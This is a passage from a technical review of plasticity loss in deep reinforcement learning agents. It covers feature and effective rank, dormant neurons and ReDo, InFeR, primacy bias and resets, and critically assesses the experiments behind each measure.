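The measured decline may overstate the loss of plasticity. Each checkpoint was tested on its own replay buffer, and a better agent may have collected more varied states that are harder to fit. Training a fresh network on the same buffer would have separated this effect from lost plasticity. The targets were also not corrected for the larger outputs of trained networks, as they were in the 2023 probe tasks, and this may have put late checkpoints at a disadvantage.

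### Feature rank when rewards are rare

Fitting random functions from every checkpoint is expensive, so Lyle and colleagues also used a cheaper measure. They passed n states through the network and collected the outputs of the last hidden layer, its features, in a matrix Φ with one row per state. The singular values σ of such a matrix give the strength of each independent direction in it. The feature rank is the number of directions stronger than a small cutoff ε, after scaling for the number of states:

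$$\hat{\rho} = \left|\left\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Phi\right) : \sigma > \varepsilon\right\}\right|$$

A network with a high feature rank can give different values to different states by changing only its output layer. If the rank is low, the output layer receives similar features for many states, and the earlier layers have to change first.

They compared Pong, where points come often, with Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never reaches the first reward. The agents were Double DQN, QR-DQN and a version of Double DQN that also predicts random made-up rewards. Feature rank was higher in Pong. It fell consistently only where rewards were rare, and QR-DQN's fell most sharply. The agent that predicted made-up rewards kept a higher rank in Montezuma's Revenge and scored more there.

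Rare rewards probably have this effect because the agent can learn only that every state is worth zero. Without a reward, the target is 0.99 times the target network's estimate for the next state. If the network fitted its targets exactly, its values would shrink by 1% at each refresh of the target network. After 500 refreshes, or 16 million frames, less than 1% of the original values would remain.

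The network can reach zero by shrinking its features. Lyle and colleagues analysed an idealised case with infinitely many outputs, fixed output weights and no reward. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, the features at time t are

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

so every direction decays exponentially and the feature rank goes to zero. Real agents differ from this model, but it may explain why QR-DQN did worst. QR-DQN has many separate outputs, and without rewards all of them push the features towards zero. ReLU units make this worse, since a feature near zero can slip into the negative range and get stuck there.

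In one run, an agent played a modified Pong in which it was not penalized when its opponent scored. It scored no points during its initial random play, and its features collapsed. After several million frames, the feature rank rose sharply, and soon afterwards the agent solved the game. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently high feature rank is necessary for learning. But a single run can't rule out the simpler explanation that the agent eventually scored a point, and the reward both restored the features and taught it the game.

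The wider evidence on feature rank is mixed. In games where Rainbow remains below human level, it mostly scores less than half the human score when its feature rank is low and tends to do better when the rank is high. Its rank also fell in most of the 57 games after the first checkpoint at 10 million frames, even though an improving agent should see more varied states. In dense-reward games, however, the ability to fit random functions declined without a consistent fall in rank, and rank sometimes rose. Lyle conjectured that feature rank mostly reflects which functions a network learns easily, and that it is useful as a check for extreme collapse that takes little compute.

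### Two ways of counting rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported falling rank in DQN, using a different count. Their effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together make up 99% of the sum of all singular values:

$$\mathrm{srank}_{\delta}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1 - \delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

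Suppose a network has five features whose scaled singular values are 6, 3, 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, which add up to 10. The first two make up 90% of the total and the first three 99.9%, so the effective rank is 3. Three of the values exceed 0.01, so the feature rank is also 3. If all the features shrink enough by the same factor, the feature rank falls but the effective rank stays at 3.

| Scaled singular values | Feature rank (ε = 0.01) | Effective rank (δ = 0.01) |
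|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | 3 | 3 |
| The same values divided by 100 | 2 | 3 |
| The same values divided by 1,000 | 0 | 3 |

Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the feature matrix's singular values, so it does not change when the features shrink evenly towards zero. Feature rank can detect this shrinkage, but it would also change if a network rescaled its features and compensated in the output weights.

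Papers name these rank measures inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues call Kumar and colleagues' formula "stable rank", while *Mind the Phase* (2026) uses "effective rank" for a measure based on entropy. *Mind the Phase* also measures the rank of the weight matrices and notes that features can collapse even when the weights have high rank.

### How bootstrapping could lower the rank

Kumar and colleagues worked mostly with offline agents, which learn from a fixed dataset. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank fell, and on Atari it dropped to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Scores usually fell at about the same time. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the loss of rank. Agents that learned by playing also lost rank, and more updates per environment step made the rank fall earlier and further.

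To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of training at a time. Some of these tests used a gridworld, a small environment where they could compute exact values.

| Change to the training | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Fresh weights before each round of fitting (gridworld) | Falls |
| A fixed policy, with bootstrapped targets | Falls |
| Targets from rewards actually collected, without bootstrapping | Does not fall |
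| Exact values of the agent's changing policy as targets (gridworld) | Does not fall significantly |

The changing policy was therefore not responsible, since rank fell when the policy was fixed and held up when the policy changed but the targets were exact. The drops in rank had bootstrapping in common. The result with fresh weights also bears on whether low rank is a loss of plasticity. If a new network also ends up with low rank after fitting the same targets, the low rank comes at least partly from the targets and not from damage left by earlier training, so by itself it would not count as a loss of plasticity.

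The theoretical argument has two parts. The first concerns ordinary gradient descent in a network of N layers without activation functions. There, a singular value of the features grows at a rate proportional to

$$\sigma_r^{\,2 - \frac{2}{N-1}}$$

multiplied by a term for how strongly the gradient pushes in that direction. With five layers, the exponent is 1.5. A singular value of 4 then grows eight times as fast as a singular value of 1 under an equal push, so it pulls further ahead. This happens in supervised learning too, where it often helps networks to generalise.

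Second, bootstrapping repeats the process. Each round's targets come from the previous network, so a network that has lost some directions produces targets that can be fit almost without them. New rewards and transitions can add directions back, but this effect disappears as the values settle and each target approaches the previous prediction. Small losses of rank then accumulate from round to round.

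Kumar and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified model in which the values after k rounds are a linear function of the rewards. If a direction has strength s in a single round, with s below 1, its strength after k rounds is

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{k-1} = \frac{1 - s^k}{1 - s}$$

For example, a direction with s = 0.9 and one with s = 0.1 both have strength 1 after one round. After ten rounds their strengths are 6.5 and 1.1, and in the limit they are 10 and 1.1, so the first direction ends up about nine times as strong.

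This model does not show that the concentration is harmful, because the same sum appears when the values converge to the correct ones, which also combine rewards over many steps. The evidence of harm comes from the experiments. In the gridworld, the error in predicting the optimal values from the features rose as the rank fell. In Seaquest, the network became worse at fitting its own targets, and its score plateaued.

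The researchers tested a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest singular values. On a small fixed dataset, it improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. For agents that learned by playing, it raised Rainbow's median score by about 20% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. They concluded that the penalty treated a symptom rather than the root cause.

### Where rank and score come apart

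Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link between effective rank and score on a much larger set of offline agents. With one algorithm and a narrow range of learning rates, agents with higher rank scored better. When they included more models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

The activation function and the learning rate had the largest effects on rank. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, raised the final effective rank by about 67 directions, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54. Among 256 configurations trained on Asterix and Gravitar, rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. A strong auxiliary training objective also prevented the collapse but made the agents play worse. Agents that learned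 to copy the actions in the dataset had a much higher rank than DQN but scored lower.

One reason is that a low rank can have opposite causes. In ReLU networks, the rank first collapsed within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, without hurting the score. It rose again as the agent learned more complex behaviour. With long enough training it often collapsed a second time, and the score often fell with it. An agent with a low rank may therefore have barely started learning because its learning rate is too small, or have broken down because its learning rate is too large.

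Only the second collapse from the original finding held up. It coincided with many dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input. A dead unit contributes no direction, so a layer with 500 dead units out of 512 has an effective rank of at most 12. Scores were poor only when the rank was severely low. The correlation between rank and score was strong only for ReLU networks after long training, but the standard DQN agent fits that description quite well. More recently, *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* found that the rank of an ordinary agent still falls steadily in Beam Rider, Asterix and Demon Attack.

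Gulcehre and colleagues also doubted that bootstrapping fully explained the collapse. The agents that copied actions did not bootstrap, but they also lost rank and accumulated dead units at high learning rates. DQN did so at lower rates, so bootstrapping seems to make the collapse easier to trigger without being its only cause.

The more recent paper *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* analyzes a different matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which records how much an update on one input changes the prediction for another. In a sufficiently large network, random starting weights make this matrix full-rank with probability 1, which helps training reach zero error. An agent starts each new fitting problem from the weights it learned on the last one, so the guarantee no longer applies. This explains why the rank could fall but doesn't prove that it must.

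### What InFeR's gains show about the cause

Lyle and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse, with a method called Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR). They added ten extra linear outputs to the last hidden layer and stored a copy of the network's initial weights θ₀. During training, a penalty keeps the extra outputs gᵢ close to their initial values, multiplied by a constant β = 100:

$$L_{\mathrm{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\right)^2\right]$$

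The network must therefore preserve some of the distinctions it made between states before training, even when they don't help it play the game. On the MNIST sequence, InFeR removed most of the loss of plasticity. On Atari, it usually raised the feature rank, and it improved Rainbow's overall results across 57 games. The gains were mostly in games where Rainbow played far below human level, and InFeR slowed learning in others, such as Asteroids and James Bond.

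The most informative case is Montezuma's Revenge, where Double DQN normally scores nothing throughout training. With InFeR, and still exploring only by taking occasional random actions, it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. InFeR adds no information about the game and no exploration strategy, so the improvement must start with the network, and poor exploration is not the only reason that agents fail at this game.

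Exploration could still be part of how InFeR helps. An agent with collapsed features assigns nearly the same values to every screen, so its choices hardly depend on what it sees. If InFeR keeps the values different across screens, the agent may try different actions in different places and reach the first reward by luck. In that case, preserving the features helps mainly by changing the data that the agent collects.

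Lyle and colleagues ran two further experiments to study how InFeR works. In the first, they gave Rainbow's output layer extra features from a fixed random network. This did not help, so InFeR must do more than keep a few random features available, and probably acts on the earlier layers. In the second, they doubled the width of the last hidden layer. In the games where InFeR had hurt performance, this reduced the harm, removed it or turned it into a gain. They concluded that InFeR limits how far the whole network drifts from its starting point, which deprives a small network of some of the flexibility it needs.

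InFeR is weak evidence that low rank itself is the cause, because it changes many properties of the network at once. The penalty of Kumar and colleagues targeted the singular values more directly and made online DQN worse. A later experiment with 128 small DQN agents tested rank as a cause more systematically. InFeR also succeeded in Montezuma's Revenge, where plasticity injection had a negligible effect, possibly because by the earliest injection, at 25 million frames, an agent without rewards had already lost the distinctions in its encoder that a new head would need.

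## Inactive neurons in DQN, moving targets and changing data

The most severe rank collapses in DQN agents coincided with large numbers of dead ReLU units. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tracked inactive units throughout training and investigated whether moving targets or changing data produce them.

### Scoring a neuron

They pass a batch of states x through the network and average the size of each neuron's output hᵢ(x). Dividing this by the average for the whole layer of H neurons gives the neuron's score:

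$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but with this formula they average 1 and so sum to H.

Suppose the outputs of four neurons in a layer average 5.86, 2.00, 0.10 and 0.04. The layer average is 2.00, which gives these scores:

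| Neuron | Average output | Score | τ = 0 | τ = 0.025 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.86 | 2.93 | active | active | active |
| B | 2.00 | 1.00 | active | active | active |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | active | active | dormant |
| D | 0.04 | 0.02 | active | dormant | dormant |

Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to diagnose the problem and the two higher thresholds to decide which neurons to repair. At the higher thresholds, a neuron can become dormant even if its own output stays the same. For example, if A's average output rose to 77.86, the layer average would be 20, and B's score would drop to 0.1. At τ = 0, only neurons that output exactly zero for the whole batch count as dormant. In a ReLU network these are dead units, at least for that batch. No gradient reaches their incoming weights, so they can recover only if the earlier layers change what they receive.

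### Holding the inputs or the targets still

The first experiments trained ordinary DQN agents on Demon Attack and Asterix, with five runs per game. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. It also rose in other Atari games, in a DQN variant built for short training runs, and when SAC, an agent with separate actor and critic networks, controlled simulated robots. Inputs and targets both change while an agent plays, so the researchers then held one or both constant.

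The first experiment trained a small convolutional network to classify 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, for 100 passes through the data. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell. Shuffling the labels every 20 passes made the number rise, with a jump at each shuffle. Because the images stayed the same, changing the targets was enough to make neurons dormant.

The experimenters next trained DQN agents on a fixed dataset of Atari play. The inputs no longer changed, but the targets kept changing because the agents still bootstrapped, and dormant neurons still accumulated. When the experimenters replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant neurons fell.

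| Training | Inputs | Targets | Dormant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN playing Atari | change | change | increase |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | fixed | fixed | decrease |
| CIFAR-10, reshuffled labels | fixed | change | increase |
| DQN on a fixed dataset | fixed | change | increase |
| Fixed dataset, fixed random targets | fixed | fixed | decrease |

Sokar and colleagues concluded that non-stationary targets are the main source of dormant neurons and that non-stationary inputs do not appear to be a major factor.

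The offline experiment shows that neurons can become dormant even when the inputs don't drift. No experiment combined changing inputs with fixed targets, so input drift could still add to the problem in an agent that learns while playing.

In offline training, if the network overrates an action that is rare in the dataset, the agent cannot try that action and correct the estimate, so the inflated value feeds into later targets. Klein and colleagues describe how such overestimates produce large errors and gradients, which enlarge the weights and lead to further overestimation. Some neurons may therefore have become dormant during offline training because the targets were too large, rather than because the targets moved.

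The control with random targets does not settle this, because those targets are not only fixed but also differ from bootstrapped ones in size and structure. A closer control would use the values predicted by a saved agent, which are realistic but fixed.

### What dormant neurons cost the agent

The researchers ran four further tests of whether dormant neurons matter. In the first, they compared the current set of dormant neurons in the last hidden layer with the earlier set to see whether neurons recover. The overlap coefficient is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. If 10 neurons were dormant earlier, 30 are dormant now and 9 are in both sets, the overlap is 0.9. The coefficient rose during training, which suggests that dormant neurons usually stay dormant. Some of the rise is expected simply because more neurons become dormant, though. If 400 of 512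 neurons are dormant, a smaller set chosen at random would have an expected overlap of 0.78 with them.

They then removed each neuron once it became dormant during training, and the agents scored as well as before. This confirms that the neurons were not about to become useful again. It does not show that their dormancy hurt the agent, and on its own it might even suggest that the agent had neurons to spare. To test whether the agent could use more working neurons, the experimenters had to give it some.

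Higher replay ratios produced more dormant neurons, and the score dropped as their number rose. Over 10 million frames, a ratio of 0.25 gives 625,000 updates and a ratio of 2 gives 5 million. The link between dormant neurons and the score is only a correlation, because training many times on the same data could also lower the score in other ways, such as by overfitting to early experience.

The fourth test comes closest to measuring loss of plasticity directly. The researchers trained a DQN agent on Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1, or about 10 million updates, which left its network with many dormant neurons. They then trained that network and a freshly initialised one to reproduce the outputs of a good DQN agent, using an ordinary regression loss. The fresh network improved steadily, while the previously trained one got worse.

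The worn network had clearly lost plasticity, but 10 million updates had also changed it in other ways, including the size of its weights. Repairing only its dormant neurons before the regression would have separated their effect from that of the other changes. The number of dormant neurons also kept growing in the worn network, even though its new targets were fixed. This suggests that a damaged network can go on losing neurons after the targets stop moving, which counts somewhat against the view that moving targets are the main source of dormant neurons.

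### Recycling dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues' remedy is called ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons". Every 1,000 steps, it does the following:

1. Score every neuron on a batch of 64 states.
2. Give each dormant neuron new random incoming weights.
3. Set that neuron's outgoing weights to zero.

The new neuron responds to some states, but it doesn't affect the prediction at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Those weights receive a gradient because the neuron's output is no longer zero, so the network can start using the neuron within a few updates. At τ = 0, the repair leaves the network's predictions unchanged, as plasticity injection does. At τ = 0.1, it removes some weak contributions, which changes the predictions slightly.

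The researchers tested ReDo with DQN on 17 Atari games, mostly in runs of 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual length. Without ReDo, the IQM collapsed as the replay ratio rose. ReDo prevented this and let the agents benefit from the extra updates, including with a larger network and with targets that count three steps of real reward before bootstrapping. They also compared agents that made the same number of updates on fewer frames. ReDo agents that trained at a ratio of 1 on 2.5 million frames came close to those that trained at 0.25 on 10 million, while ordinary DQN did worse at the higher ratio.

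Several simpler remedies did not solve the problem at a replay ratio of 1:

- **Lower learning rate.** Cutting it to a quarter reduced the number of dormant neurons and raised the score, but many neurons still became dormant, and ReDo with the original rate did better.
- **Wider networks.** Doubling or quadrupling the width of every layer helped slightly at best, and the percentage of dormant neurons hardly changed. ReDo at the standard width did better than the wider networks without it.
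- **Leaky ReLU.** This activation function keeps a small slope below zero, so a neuron there still receives a gradient. It reduced the number of dormant neurons only slightly.
- **Weight decay and resets.** Penalising large weights and periodically resetting part of the network did about equally well, and ReDo beat both.

The width result is evidence against a simple shortage of neurons, since a network four times as wide has far more active neurons left even if the same share goes dormant. The leaky ReLU result suggests that zero gradients are not the whole explanation either.

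The best evidence that the score finds the right neurons is that performance collapsed when the experimenters instead recycled the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones. ReDo's benefit therefore depends on which neurons it replaces. But the comparison shows only that the dormant neurons were the safest to replace, not that they had made learning harder.

The recycled agents also had a somewhat higher effective rank on Demon Attack, about 471 of 512 directions against 449 for plain DQN. With a rank of 449, at most 63 units in DQN's last hidden layer could be dead, about one in eight. The layer was evidently still far from collapse after 10 million frames on this game.

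ReDo did not improve SAC on simulated robots, perhaps because the networks were larger than those tasks need. With networks half as wide, the average return on one task was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it, but the reported spreads were 953 and 648, so the difference may be due to chance.

### New labels against new inputs

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, reach a different view from experiments on images. They trained networks on one example at a time, using each example only once. In one experiment, they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way every 5,000 examples, which made the old features useless. A network trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, ended up performing much worse than one restarted after each change. The fraction of zero activations also rose for most methods, so changing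 inputs can make neurons inactive too.

In another task, the researchers kept the CIFAR-10 images the same and swapped the class labels every 2,500 examples. If "cat" becomes class 4 instead of class 3, the features that recognise cats are as useful as before, and only the output layer has to change. Most methods showed no loss of plasticity on this task. The researchers saw forgetting as the main problem, because networks kept relearning features they had learned before.

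Elsayed and Mahmood's third experiment weakens a strict version of this argument. They permuted the labels of handwritten characters with 47 classes, and most methods lost plasticity. They point out that after a swap, a class keeps its old label about 10% of the time with ten classes but only about 2% of the time with 47, so the targets change more. But a new output layer would be enough in both cases. Gradient descent updates every layer at once, so the features can change even when they don't need to.

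They also measure plasticity in an unusual way, as the fraction by which one update reduces the error on an example, or zero if the error grows. An update that reduces the error from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25. They compare the average score early in training with the average at the end, but not with the score of a fresh network.

The output-layer argument applies less well to DQN. A label swap keeps the same images grouped together, but the values of two similar screens can move apart as the agent improves. An early agent may lose a life soon after both screens, so both have a low value. A better agent may escape from only one, so it needs features that separate them. Lyle and colleagues tested this kind of change by training small networks on new random functions of the same digits, and the networks lost capacity. Sokar and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels but don't specify whether they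 swapped whole classes or reassigned each image separately. Reassigning each image separately would have required the network to learn new distinctions.

In *PLASTIC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of change by training networks on CIFAR-10 for 50,000 updates. Every 500 updates, they either added another 1% of the images to the training pool or reassigned the class labels. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input, and an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss helped mostly with new images. Resets and an activation function that keeps both the positive and negative parts of its input helped mostly with new labels.

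These results fit the link between moving targets and inactive neurons, because the methods that helped with new labels were those that keep gradients flowing. They also suggest that changing inputs cause a different kind of damage, related to the curvature of the loss landscape. On the Atari 100k benchmark, the special activation function did not help on its own, with an IQM of 0.256 against 0.258 for the base agent. The flat-seeking optimiser reached 0.325, resets 0.343 and all four methods together 0.421. Atari agents seem to suffer from both kinds of change, or at least to benefit from remedies for both.

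*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* includes both kinds of change in its theory. Each round of training starts from weights that already minimise the previous round's error. The starting gradient can therefore come only from newly collected data, which are about one part in k of the replay buffer in round k, and from changes in the targets:

$$\nabla L_k = \tfrac{1}{k}\, g_{\text{new data}} + g_{\text{target drift}}$$

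The paper concludes that gradients shrink in proportion to 1/k. But this result requires setting the target-drift term to zero, which is exact only for the last step of an episode, where there is no bootstrapping. The theory also assumes that the replay buffer keeps all past data. DQN's buffer is full after 1 million agent steps, 2% of a standard run, and from then on the share of new data stays constant. We therefore can't use this formula to determine whether moving targets or changing data matter more in DQN.

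Another experiment in the same paper is more informative about the inputs. When a simulated humanoid agent trained more often on its oldest transitions, its gradients became smaller and sparser and its score fell. The only change was which data it trained on, although older data may also be less relevant to the agent's current behaviour.

Moving targets alone can clearly produce dormant neurons, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that changing inputs do so in Atari agents. However, dormancy is only one form of damage, and the experiments that suggested changing inputs matter little measured only dormancy. Klein and colleagues call the literature on target non-stationarity conflicting. Researchers could resolve the dispute for DQN by training a second network on the states visited by a changing policy, with targets from one frozen network.

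### Low activation as a sign of a lost neuron

*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a neuron may be dormant on one set of states and active on another. In an Atari game, for example, a neuron might respond only to a late stage that is missing from the current replay buffer. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons with batches of 32 to 1,024 states, but a larger batch from the same buffer cannot show that such a neuron is active.

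Low activation can also mislead when the network is more complicated than DQN's. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score called GraMa, which has the same form as the dormancy score but uses the size of a neuron's gradient instead of its output:

$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla_{h_i} L(x)\|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L(x)\|}$$

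Activations can be a poor guide to whether a neuron is still learning, for three reasons. Some networks add together the outputs of several branches, which hides what each neuron contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero does not mean that the neuron has stopped learning. Normalisation layers rescale outputs, so their size is less informative about individual neurons.

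In a test on a large residual network that controls a simulated walking dog, ReDo missed neurons with weak gradients and reset many that still had strong ones. Removing the neurons with weak gradients reduced performance only slightly. Of 1,000 neurons that had fallen below the gradient threshold, none rose above it again later in training.

In plain ReLU networks, however, the two scores largely agree. Liu and colleagues show that a neuron that outputs zero for every input also has zero gradient, and resetting neurons by either score gave similar gains on an image task. The proof covers only neurons whose output is always exactly zero, so a neuron that fires rarely can count as dormant at τ = 0.1 and still receive a useful gradient. *PRIME* (2026) therefore distinguishes dormant neurons from "silent" ones, which have both low activations and low gradients.

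Gradients can also be a misleading measure. A neuron that ReDo has just recycled is ready to learn, but its outgoing weights are zero, so by GraMa's definition its score starts at zero. For the standard DQN network, which has plain ReLU layers, activation seems to be a reasonable measure of whether a neuron works.

A neuron can also become less useful by firing on too many inputs. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) measures a neuron's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which it is active. A ReLU that fires on every input only computes a weighted sum, as a linear unit would, but the dormancy score treats it as healthy. On a long sequence of image tasks, ReDo removed most of the silent neurons but left many firing on 75–95% of inputs, and its accuracy was lower than that of other remedies. In an experiment that added new image classes to the training set step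 by step, ReDo ended with more dormant neurons than ordinary training (62.3% against 50.0%).

They also tested Rainbow on six Atari games, where almost all its neurons fired very rarely. Shifting each neuron's threshold to keep it firing about half the time beat plain Rainbow, layer normalisation and a neuron-resetting method in four games and tied for the best score in the other two. Firing rates rose most in Demon Attack, where layer normalisation alone had left most neurons nearly inactive. The agent with adjusted thresholds also used layer normalisation, so its gain over layer normalisation alone comes from the adjustment.

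The number of inactive neurons is still a weak indicator of how well an agent can learn. A later experiment on small DQN agents found plasticity loss without inactive neurons, and Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, shows that agents can also learn to play well with many of them. These agents had random convolutional layers that never trained, followed by a trained layer of 64 units. Five Pong agents finished with between +16 and +20 points out of a possible 21, although only three to eight of the 64 units were still alive. But they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent that also trained its convolutional layers.

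The screen images are part of the explanation. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that rarely changes, so the inputs to the trained layer vary little relative to their distance from zero. A ReLU with random weights is then likely to be on for every input or off for every input, and the units that are off stay off. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every image, 59 to 63 units stayed active instead of 3 to 6. Agents then reached 18 points within 5 million steps, which none had done in 50 million steps on the original screens.

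In Breakout, the same subtraction also kept more units alive but did not clearly improve training scores. When Norton instead cut the trained layer's learning rate to 1/49, between 36 and 46 units survived, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but the agents scored lower. Most of these comparisons used a single run per setting, and a lower learning rate can slow learning by itself.

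## Too much training on early data

Dormant neurons become more common as the replay ratio rises. A high ratio also makes an agent train far more often on its first few thousand transitions, which could harm it in other ways. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) calls this problem the primacy bias, after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight. It defines the bias as a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning.

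### How often an agent reuses its first transitions

Many agents that control simulated robots keep every transition they collect and sample from the buffer uniformly. An early transition stays available for longer than a late one, and at first it has little competition. If an agent makes R updates per step with batches of B transitions, the expected number of times it trains on a transition from step i in a run of T steps is

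$$RB\sum_{t=i}^{T}\frac{1}{t} \approx RB\,\ln\frac{T}{i}$$

An agent that runs for a million steps, with one update per step and batches of 256, trains about 1,360 times on a transition from step 5,000 but only about 180 times on one from step 500,000. Raising the replay ratio to 9 multiplies both numbers by nine, so the imbalance stays the same, but the network fits its small early buffer much more closely before new data arrive.

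DQN on Atari reuses each transition far less and discards its earliest ones soon after training starts. Any lasting harm from early experience must therefore persist in the weights or in the data the agent collected later.

### Heavy priming

To see how bad early overfitting could get, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on quadruped-run, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run. SAC normally makes one update per step. After the first 100 transitions, they made 100,000 updates on those transitions alone and then resumed ordinary training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

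This "heavy priming" shows that an agent may not recover from a bad start even with plenty of new data and updates. Penalising large weights did not help at any of 11 strengths between 0.00001 and 1. The test is extreme, since nobody trains agents like this in practice. It also does not rule out that the later data were the problem, since a robot that moves badly collects poor data, and perhaps no network could have learned to run from them.

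### A fresh agent with the failed agent's data

Experimenters used a buffer-transfer test to check whether an agent performed poorly because of the data it had collected. They trained SAC with 9 updates per step, which made it perform poorly. They then started a new agent on the same task, with the same settings and random weights, and gave it the failed agent's transitions as its initial replay buffer. Over 10 runs, the new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible score.

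The failed agent's data were therefore good enough to learn from, so poor exploration cannot explain its failure. The ratio of 9 cannot explain it alone either, because both agents used it. The comparison nearly matches the definition of lost plasticity, but it measures scores rather than how well each network fits a target.

However, the new agent started with a large and varied dataset, so it never trained on a buffer with only a few transitions. The test shows that something went wrong with the first agent's network, but not what.

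A sparse-reward task gave similar evidence. DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images, made no progress on swinging up and balancing a pole, although about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal. With periodic resets, the remedy that Nikishin and colleagues proposed, it learned a nearly optimal policy. Berseth later found a similar gap between agents' best experience and what they learn from it.

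### Overfitting or runaway values

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeated the priming experiment with SAC and five seeds on an easier task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp, it concluded that the main problem is value estimates that diverge early in training, rather than overfitting. The first transitions cover only a few of the possible actions, so the critic can overestimate the value of the others, as offline agents do with actions that are rare in their dataset.

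The best evidence for this explanation is a remedy that changes neither the early data nor the number of updates. It rescales the critic's features to unit length, which limits how large the values can grow. According to Klein and colleagues, agents with this change can match unprimed agents even after strong priming. Repeated training on a few transitions therefore need not do permanent harm if the values do not grow too large.

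Nikishin and colleagues had also seen value estimates diverge. In one DrQ run on a task where a simulated walker must stand up, the estimates stayed too high for hundreds of thousands of steps. They treated divergence as one of several failures that resets fix.

There is still some evidence for overfitting. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* repeated the heavy priming experiment on image-based agents, with 2,000 transitions and 100,000 updates. Data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images, removed most of the damage. This is consistent with the network memorising its first images, although more varied images might also keep the value estimates from diverging.

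Klein and colleagues note that the field has largely shifted its attention from early overfitting to causes that are easier to measure, such as dead neurons, growing weights and falling feature rank. Some work still uses the older explanation. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), for example, describes the primacy bias as overfitting to early experience on a growing dataset.

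### Resets and the replay buffer

The reset method periodically gives the last layers of the agent's networks new random weights but keeps the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tested it on three agents. The Atari agent, SPR, extends Rainbow by also learning to predict its own future features.

| Agent and benchmark | Layers given new weights | Steps between resets | Seeds per task | IQM without resets | IQM with resets |
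|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 games of Atari 100k | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 20 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, 10 control tasks | All | 200,000 | 10 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 10 | 569 | 762 |

Atari scores are relative to human play, and control scores are out of 1,000. The table shows each agent's best result with resets and its best result without them, over several replay ratios and target lengths.

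The Atari gain from resets is fairly reliable, since the 95% intervals (0.46 to 0.51 with resets, 0.36 to 0.39 without) do not overlap. Scores rose in 18 of the 26 games. The mean score rose even more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of that increase came from one game, Up'n Down, where the score went from about 8,900 to 60,200. In Pong, resets lowered the score from 2.1 to −9.0. The evidence for SAC is weaker than for DrQ because SAC's intervals overlap (549 to 753 with resets, 389 to 609 without).

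Resets work only because the agent keeps its replay buffer. A reset erases much of what the network has learned about how to act, but the new layers can relearn from the large dataset of past experience in the buffer. On cheetah-run, a task that SAC already solved, the score dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying DrQ's buffer at each reset as well forced the agent to learn almost from scratch. *AltNet*, which resets two networks in turn and lets only the trained one act, also did worse with a buffer of 400,000 transitions than with one of 1 million.

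Several checks help to narrow down what resets repair:

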